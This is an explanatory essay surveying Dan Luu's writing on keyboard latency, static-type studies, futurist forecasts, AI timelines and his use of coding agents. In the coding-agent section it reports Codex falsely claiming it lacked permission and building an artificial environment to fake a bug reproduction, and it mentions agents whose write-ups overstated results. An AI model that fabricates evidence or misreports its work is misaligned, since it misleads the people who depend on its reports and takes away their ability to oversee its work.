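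The comparisons on a single machine are the most convincing part of the essay because only one or two things change between tests. Ranking computers by age is harder to justify. Luu tested 13 computers in 21 configurations, and only five dated from the 1970s and 1980s. Three were home computers, which took 30 to 60 ms. The other two were expensive workstations, which took 150 and 300 ms, and the second was slower than any modern machine he tried. Luu claims only that new computers are slower than *common* models of that era. The data fit this claim, but three home computers is a small sample.

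The 200 ms figure also needs care, because that PC's screen ran at only 30 Hz over its HDMI cable. With a cheap graphics card and a 60 Hz refresh rate, the PC's delay under Linux fell from 170 to 90 ms. Phones and tablets aren't directly comparable with the computers, because Luu timed scrolling on them and measured only until the first visible change. An iPad Pro with a stylus also scored 30 ms, and both Luu and The Mac Observer compared it with the Apple IIe, but the iPad's test was easier.

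Luu wanted to measure a keyboard's whole delay, so he started timing when the finger began to move. People often argue that timing should start when the key clicks or hits the bottom, because otherwise keyboards with long key travel look slow. Luu replies that manufacturers can place those points wherever they like relative to the point where the switch fires. His choice is sensible for comparing what users experience, but it mixes the keyboard's mechanical design with the speed of its electronics.

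A camera also makes it hard to see how much latency varies from one keypress to the next, according to *Measuring keyboard-to-photon latency with a light sensor* (2020), whose author stopped filming and built a sensor for that reason. Luu published one rounded figure for each setup without showing how much the measurements varied, but he warns readers not to treat a 10 ms difference as meaningful.

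The essay spread widely. Gruber (2017), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, called the explanation "just fascinating", and PC Gamer's *The latency problem* brought it to people who buy fast computers for games. Ink & Switch, a research lab, used Luu's figures alongside its own tests. Luu says his earlier essay on terminals led some terminal developers to look for delays and remove them. Before that, public terminal benchmarks had measured only how much text a terminal could process.

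### Checking the evidence on static types

In other essays Luu checks what other people have measured. Programmers have long argued about static types. In a statically typed language, the compiler works out what kind of value each part of a program should hold, such as a number or text, and rejects mismatches before the program runs. A dynamically typed language finds them only while the program runs. Some advocates make very strong claims, and one called it unethical to go without static types if you have promised customers a reliable service.

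For *Literature review on the benefits of static types* (November 2014), Luu went through sixteen papers, talks and informal comparisons. His harshest criticism was of a study by Ray and colleagues, who had counted bug fixes in 729 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and concluded that static typing was somewhat better. A reader pointed out that their three leading TypeScript projects, bitcoin, litecoin and qBittorrent, were written in C++. GitHub had misclassified the projects' translation files, which contain few bugs, as TypeScript. One of the leading Perl projects was a 70-line script with no Perl in it. The study also found bugs by searching programmers' notes for certain words, so its results depended on how carefully each project recorded its bugs.

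Later work supported him. In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and estimated that 36% of the changes labeled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. After their corrections, only four of the original eleven languages still had an unusual bug rate, and the differences were tiny.

In the controlled experiments, researchers timed people on small tasks and usually found little effect. One group had 33 people fix code in Java, which is statically typed, and in Groovy, which doesn't have to be. The participants fixed type errors faster in Java, but the language made no difference for logic errors. Although the researchers avoided loops to keep the tasks simple, the differences between programmers were larger than the differences between languages on all but two tasks.

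Luu counted only three experiments with an effect large enough to matter in practice, and each had a serious flaw. The oddest was a contest in hardware design, his old field. Fourteen engineers had 90 minutes to design a small counter. Five of the nine who used Verilog, which is untyped, produced a working design. The five who used VHDL, which is typed, all failed to finish, even though four of them accidentally got six extra minutes. But engineers don't normally have to finish a chip component in 90 minutes, and the effort that types require might be worthwhile on a longer job.

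He concluded that most studies find very small effects, if any, and probably don't cover the situations programmers care about. He also told readers that he is biased toward languages with expressive types, though he hasn't noticed that they make him more productive.

Andreas Stefik, who coauthored three of the experiments, called the review "a serious misrepresentation of our studies". Luu quoted this at the end of the essay, along with praise from another researcher whose work he had covered. But he had muted Stefik on Twitter by then, and he admits he may have missed a more detailed reply. Stefik's quoted messages don't identify a mistake, but Luu would have done better to find out what Stefik meant.

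Newer evidence complicates "very small effects, if any". *To type or not to type* (2017), a summary of a paper by Gao and colleagues, conservatively estimates that adding types to JavaScript programs would have prevented about 15% of the bugs that reached the shared code. Many managers would consider that a large improvement. The estimate doesn't directly contradict Luu, because he was also asking about productivity, and the 15% leaves out the work of adding the types. Coding agents may reduce that work. Willison wrote in February 2026 that he was coming around to types after more than 25 years, since an agent can now do the extra typing.

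Luu had complained that researchers mostly studied small tasks and ignored languages where types are optional. *Privacy-Respecting Type Error Telemetry at Scale* (Greenman, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2024), which cites his review, studied such a language using data from more than 340,000 programming sessions on the game platform Roblox. Sessions without type checking outnumbered those with it by about 100 to 1. That is good evidence about what people choose when types are optional, but it can't show whether the people who chose types wrote better programs.

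### Keeping a list of errors

Luu (2021) started a public list of the errors on his blog that he considers fairly serious, and explained how most of them happened. He leaves out typos and wrong dates that don't affect the argument. Many of the entries come from his first three months of blogging.

One entry concerns a 2016 essay on why building a search engine is harder than it looks. Luu had used figures from someone who worked on one, but when he later measured for himself, he found they were wrong by several orders of magnitude (a factor of at least 100). He still thinks the essay's main point is true, but those figures no longer support it.

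Luu made the other large numerical mistake himself, in a 2024 essay on why big platforms are bad at handling fraud and spam. He divided two numbers the wrong way round and got a percentage that was also off by orders of magnitude. A reader, Sophia Wisdom, noticed within hours, and he fixed it immediately. His trusted draft readers had evidently missed it.

The listed errors come from secondhand figures, misreadings, careless arithmetic and poor judgment, and none is in a measurement he made himself. This is some reason to trust his measurements more than his asides, though not a strong one, because an error is listed only if somebody notices it. Readers can spot a wrong percentage much more easily than a wrong latency figure, which they could check only with the same old computer and a fast camera. His mistaken statement that Intel acquired Centaur might not qualify for the list even now,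 because his argument about testing doesn't depend on it.

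## What has he written about technology forecasts and AI?

In September 2022 Luu published a 30,000-word essay checking past predictions by futurists, writers known for forecasting technology and society decades ahead. He had been reading forecasts by people who try to work out what humanity will face in 10 to 50 years so they can choose what to work on now. Few of them had been forecasting long enough to have a track record, so he graded older forecasters to see which methods had worked.

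### Grading the futurists

Luu didn't want to choose the forecasters himself, so he took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He dropped six, mostly because they were obscure or had made few predictions he could grade. Of the remaining eight, only three had made enough precise predictions, for dates that had already passed, for him to calculate an accuracy rate.

He graded each prediction as written and skipped any statement that something "may" happen, since nothing could prove it false. He leniently gave credit for predictions that came true for a different reason from the one the futurist gave. Nobody on the list did well, so he added some people he remembered as good predictors.

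| Predictor | Source of the name | What Luu counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia | a published list of his predictions | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Wikipedia | roughly the first half of a 1997 book | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | Wikipedia | a 1998 book | 10% |
| Steve Yegge | Luu's memory | nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan | Luu's memory | 23 bets, by Caplan's own count | 100% |

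Luu rated Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, while Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had credited him with 86%. Diamandis cited a list on Wikipedia, so Luu retrieved the version that was online at the time and checked the predictions. He found that 4 out of 59 were correct, or 7 out of 62 if he included three doubtful ones.

Luu blames much of this on what he calls "rounding up". For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so people would gain time faster than they used it up. The actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and a plain graph showed that it was slowing.

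Most of the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything and knew little about the subjects of their predictions. Kaku, a physicist, thought microprocessors would be obsolete by 2020 but fiber optics would not, because fiber optics rely on quantum effects. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. The futurists also seldom examined their failed predictions, though Yegge, a programmer, thought people had graded him too generously.

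Luu found the best predictions in memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders from the 1990s, though the memos included too few dates for him to score them. The leaders foresaw that the web browser could become a more important platform than Windows, and how Microsoft might lose control of it. Luu attributes their accuracy to deep knowledge of the subject and access to good information. He had once found these memos eerily prescient, but after he joined Google in 2013, many trends that were hard to see from outside seemed fairly obvious.

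The essay's evidence that the futurists failed is stronger than its evidence for why others succeeded. Luu picked the successful predictors because he remembered them being right, and he says this may have biased the comparison. He doubts that Yegge was just lucky, since Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. But a fair test of expertise would start with experts chosen before anyone knew how their predictions had turned out. Luu mentions that Steve Ballmer had information as good as Gates's and still said the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share.

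Philip Tetlock also found that people with one big idea predict badly. Luu read Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* after writing 98% of the essay, so the finding gives him some independent support. But Tetlock's good forecasters mostly made predictions outside their own fields, so his results support careful research more than long expertise.

Comparing hit rates also means little unless the predictions were similarly hard. Caplan, an economist, waits for someone to say something extreme and then bets against it. He gave 1-to-100 odds on one bet, and won another by a month when Britain left the European Union in January 2020. Luu admits this method can't be used to predict a big change until it is already very likely. Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead, a much shorter range than Kaku's, although Luu says the futurists' short-range predictions were also far below 50% accuracy.

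Luu disagrees with people who think Kurzweil deserves extra credit for bold predictions, arguing that the predictions Kurzweil got right were dull, such as that the economy would not collapse. In a forum discussion of the essay, one reader objected that predicting an unlikely event a year too early is a very different error from predicting one that never happens. That is a fair criticism of pass-or-fail grading, but it doesn't excuse the life-expectancy prediction, which Kurzweil was still postponing in 2016.

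### The case against longtermist forecasts

In a long appendix, Luu discussed longtermists, who give great weight to how today's actions affect the far future. He responded mainly to Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the time and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky described a project he had commissioned from Arb Research to grade nonfiction predictions by three science fiction writers. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding unclear cases and near misses, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. On the hardest predictions, Asimov got 48% and Clarke 58%, but Heinlein got only 1 of 17. Karnofsky reasoned that these were casual guesses, and that people who spend thousands of hours on AI forecasts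 should do at least as well.

Luu counts a near miss as a miss. If all the cases Karnofsky left out count as misses, the three scores fall to 35%, 40% and 28%. Luu also says Arb gave credit for statements he wouldn't call predictions, including a series of questions about computers in sports, but he accepts that the three writers did significantly better than the futurists he evaluated. If Karnofsky is right that the three were guessing with little research, their results fit poorly with Luu's explanation.

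Luu and Karnofsky also disagreed about Kurzweil's record, which Karnofsky placed between "mediocre" and "fine". One of Karnofsky's sources was a project in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). About 12% of all the ratings were "true", but volunteers could skip predictions, so this wasn't the share of predictions that came true. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three rounded to "true". A forum reader got the same result using averages, but found six using the median rating and fourteen using the most common one. Between 3% and 13% of the predictions therefore counted as true, depending on the method. Karnofsky also reported that 52% of the ratings were "false", so much of the dispute is about what counts as "fine".

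The most important report Luu criticized was Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. To estimate when AI might transform the world, it compares the computing power needed to train such an AI with biological quantities, like the computation evolution performed. Karnofsky's summary put the chance of such an AI at about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100.

According to Luu, the report's probability for 2100 ranges from 34% if computers never improve to 88% if computing is free and unlimited, so the answer depends heavily on how cheap computing will get. He says the author had no deep expertise in chips and no basis for the number used. The report's forecast was a millionfold improvement, with ten-thousandfold as the conservative estimate. Luu trusts such a model less than a plain guess, because it makes the guess look more certain than it is. He would have found 10%, 50% or 80% plausible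 as a plain guess for 2100, and he didn't say the forecast was too high.

Luu made an error of his own when he cited the blogger nostalgebraist, who had tested how the report's answer changed with its assumptions. Luu first wrote that a sixfold improvement in computing raised the probability from 34% to 52%. Nostalgebraist had actually compared no improvement with an 864-fold improvement (144 times 6). A reader, ESRogs, pointed this out, and Luu corrected the essay. Luu explains that he had first read the passage correctly, but changed his mind and added the wrong version in a last-minute edit. He was unsure of it at the time, and repeating the calculation would have shown him the mistake.

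Luu says his conclusion didn't depend on the exact numbers, but the correct ones weaken it. A further ten-thousandfold improvement raises the probability from 52% to 78%, an average of only 6.5 percentage points per tenfold improvement. Another forum reader, who disclosed a personal tie to Cotra, replied that physics and past trends limit how wrong the hardware estimate can be, and that uncertainty about how much training AI needs matters more. Luu can still fairly ask for a better reason behind the hardware figure, but it affects the result less than he first thought.

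Luu doesn't appear to have published a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In the appendix he calls himself "some random person who doesn't work in AI risk" and tells readers that their guess about AI timelines is as good as his.

### Competing with bad service

In *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans* (2015), Luu argued that AI only has to match apathetic people in a badly designed system to replace workers. People who doubted that this would happen usually compared AI with an ideal human. Luu described an institution that sent out a form nobody could legally complete, then rejected it without explaining the problem. He compared this to a 1980s compiler that reports an error and stops.

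Companies will also accept worse service if it is cheap enough. They had already replaced many people with phone menus, which customers hate. Luu didn't expect automation to fix a bad company. He suggested that companies tend to buy automated service about as good as the service their employees give. He wasn't sure that computers would match helpful people working in a well-designed system within his lifetime.

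Luu returned to the argument in 2023, writing that companies had cut customer service departments "to the bone" and mostly replaced them with AI. In July 2026 he reported that over the past year, his median customer service contact with an AI had been better than his median contact with a human, excluding in-person service. He thought a well-paid human would still beat all but perhaps one of the AI systems he had used, but said companies don't want to pay for one. This is one customer's impression, with no count of the contacts. It supports his point about quality, but job losses also depend on cost and on how much service people want.

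### Working with agents that make things up

The July 2026 essay is mainly about coding agents, AI models that write, run and change code over many steps with little supervision. Luu's own tests cover models up to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and both companies have since released stronger ones.

In mid-2025 he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. It gave several obviously wrong answers, then a plausible one that it said a test had confirmed. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission, then made a video in a different browser setup. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried the same thing by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial environment to produce the failure.

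He reacted by using agents more. He thinks much of the skill in using them is knowing how they fail and building checks to catch those failures. When he asks agents to explain a bug, they are wrong about half the time, but making them run code to test the explanation removes most of the wrong answers. Having several agents check each other also helps, especially if he tells some of them to be contrarian.

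The same approach explains why he prefers heavy randomized testing to human review. One person with agents can produce more code than ten people can read, and anything the tests don't protect soon gets worse. Agents write poor tests when simply asked for them. The random test generators they write also miss basic cases, but on most projects these generators still find real and often serious bugs within minutes. Luu uses customer complaints to find what the tests missed. At work, he built a system that turns support tickets into proposed fixes and tries to add a test for each bug.

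He also used agents to match past outages with support tickets, and found that outages typically affected about 200 users for every ticket. The analysis took him about 15 minutes, and he thinks it would otherwise have taken a couple of days.

His case for skipping review still rests mostly on Centaur, where people wrote the code. The colleagues who review the ticket system's fixes have found no false alarms so far, which is encouraging but isn't evidence of what would happen without their review.

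### The Azul program

Luu's best example of steering agents is a program that plays the board game Azul. When he started, GPT-5.1 and 5.2 were current, and he knew nothing about writing game programs. After about 5 hours of his own time, he considered the program better than any human. After about 20 hours, it was well ahead of every other Azul program he could find. The player he calls the Azul world champion said it "def seems stronger than me", but added that a real test would require slower games.

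Every direction the agents suggested on their own was bad. Luu later tried again with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and all three failed in the same ways. Only Fable 5 could continue on its own after 15 to 20 corrections.

Progress was hard to measure because a program that learns by playing itself can get much better at beating its old versions without improving against anyone else. The program also almost always opened in column 2. That column is the best on average, so the program kept returning to it and learned little about the others. Making the program value column 2 less would have hidden the symptom without fixing the cause. Luu instead had it copy some training games partway through and swap the columns, so that a nearly full column 2 became, say, a nearly full column 4. The program learned that finishing column 4 could win, then that it was worth building up earlier, and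 eventually it chose sensible openings.

Luu helped because he knew how to measure things and look for the cause behind a symptom, and the agents were poor at both. He had no background in AI, so he wasn't relying on the deep subject knowledge he praised in 2022.

### Fifty runs of caveman mode

Colleagues kept recommending "caveman mode", which makes an agent write in clipped phrases. Its makers claimed that it cut the amount of text a model generates, which users pay for, by as much as 75%. Luu had an agent write three small benchmarks, spending about 15 seconds of his own time on each, and ran GPT-5.5 with and without caveman mode. On the first task, making a piece of code run faster, the average cost per run came out like this:

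| Runs of each | Caveman | Normal | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.10 | $23.10 | 48% |
| 2 | $12.45 | $40.38 | 69% |
| 50 | $17.97 | $24.21 | 26% |

Someone who stopped after two runs would have confirmed the advertised saving, but the averages imply that the second normal run cost $57.66, more than twice the average for a normal run. This variation in results when the same model repeats the same task is called run-to-run variance.

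Quality varied too. Over fifty runs of each version, the code averaged 1.03 times its original speed with caveman mode and 1.01 times without. Single runs had a standard deviation of 0.075. If that holds for both versions, the uncertainty in the difference is 0.075 × √(2/50), or 0.015, which is three-quarters of the 0.02 difference. It would take about 110 runs of each to make the difference twice the uncertainty.

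A statistical analysis put the probability that caveman mode produced better code at 96% on the first task, 17% on a second optimization task, and 4% on writing a game program. Luu then tried other models and settings, found no consistent pattern, and decided caveman mode wasn't worth using.

He thinks the same problem makes most public rankings useless for choosing a model. In DeepSWE, a set of about 100 programming tasks, the best models pass most of the easy tasks every time and fail most of the hard ones every time. A few tasks in between decide the ranking, and changing some of them would put a different model first. Another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, ranks OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the opposite order.

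Luu also points out that Anthropic's business grew faster while OpenAI led most of these benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because factors such as price and habit also affect customers' choices. His better argument is that an average doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Max Bittker, who benchmarks models for a living, agrees about the noise but says that after enough testing he is confident in some general comparisons. For example, he says Opus models handle confusing situations better than Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models.

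### Can agents direct experiments?

Luu writes that every data analysis he has seen an agent do without much guidance was "completely bogus". In one, Opus 4.8 concluded that a task was using 514% of a resource, when the maximum possible was 100%. He thinks agents are bad at deciding what to try next and at understanding the results. He still finds them very useful for analysis, because correcting a wrong analysis can take five minutes, while doing the work himself would take days.

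*TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) reports more favorable results. Models designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate agent did the coding. The study recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than those Luu tested, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the experts. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but all of it is above the human level. Luu's general claim that agents direct experiments badly is therefore out of date for tasks like these, where researchers have already chosen the problem and how to score it.

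Agents did much worse when they had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked them to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Luu used both models, and they failed much as he describes. But the test is early and uses a single method, and both models are older than Opus 5.5.

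Newer models still have trouble with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.
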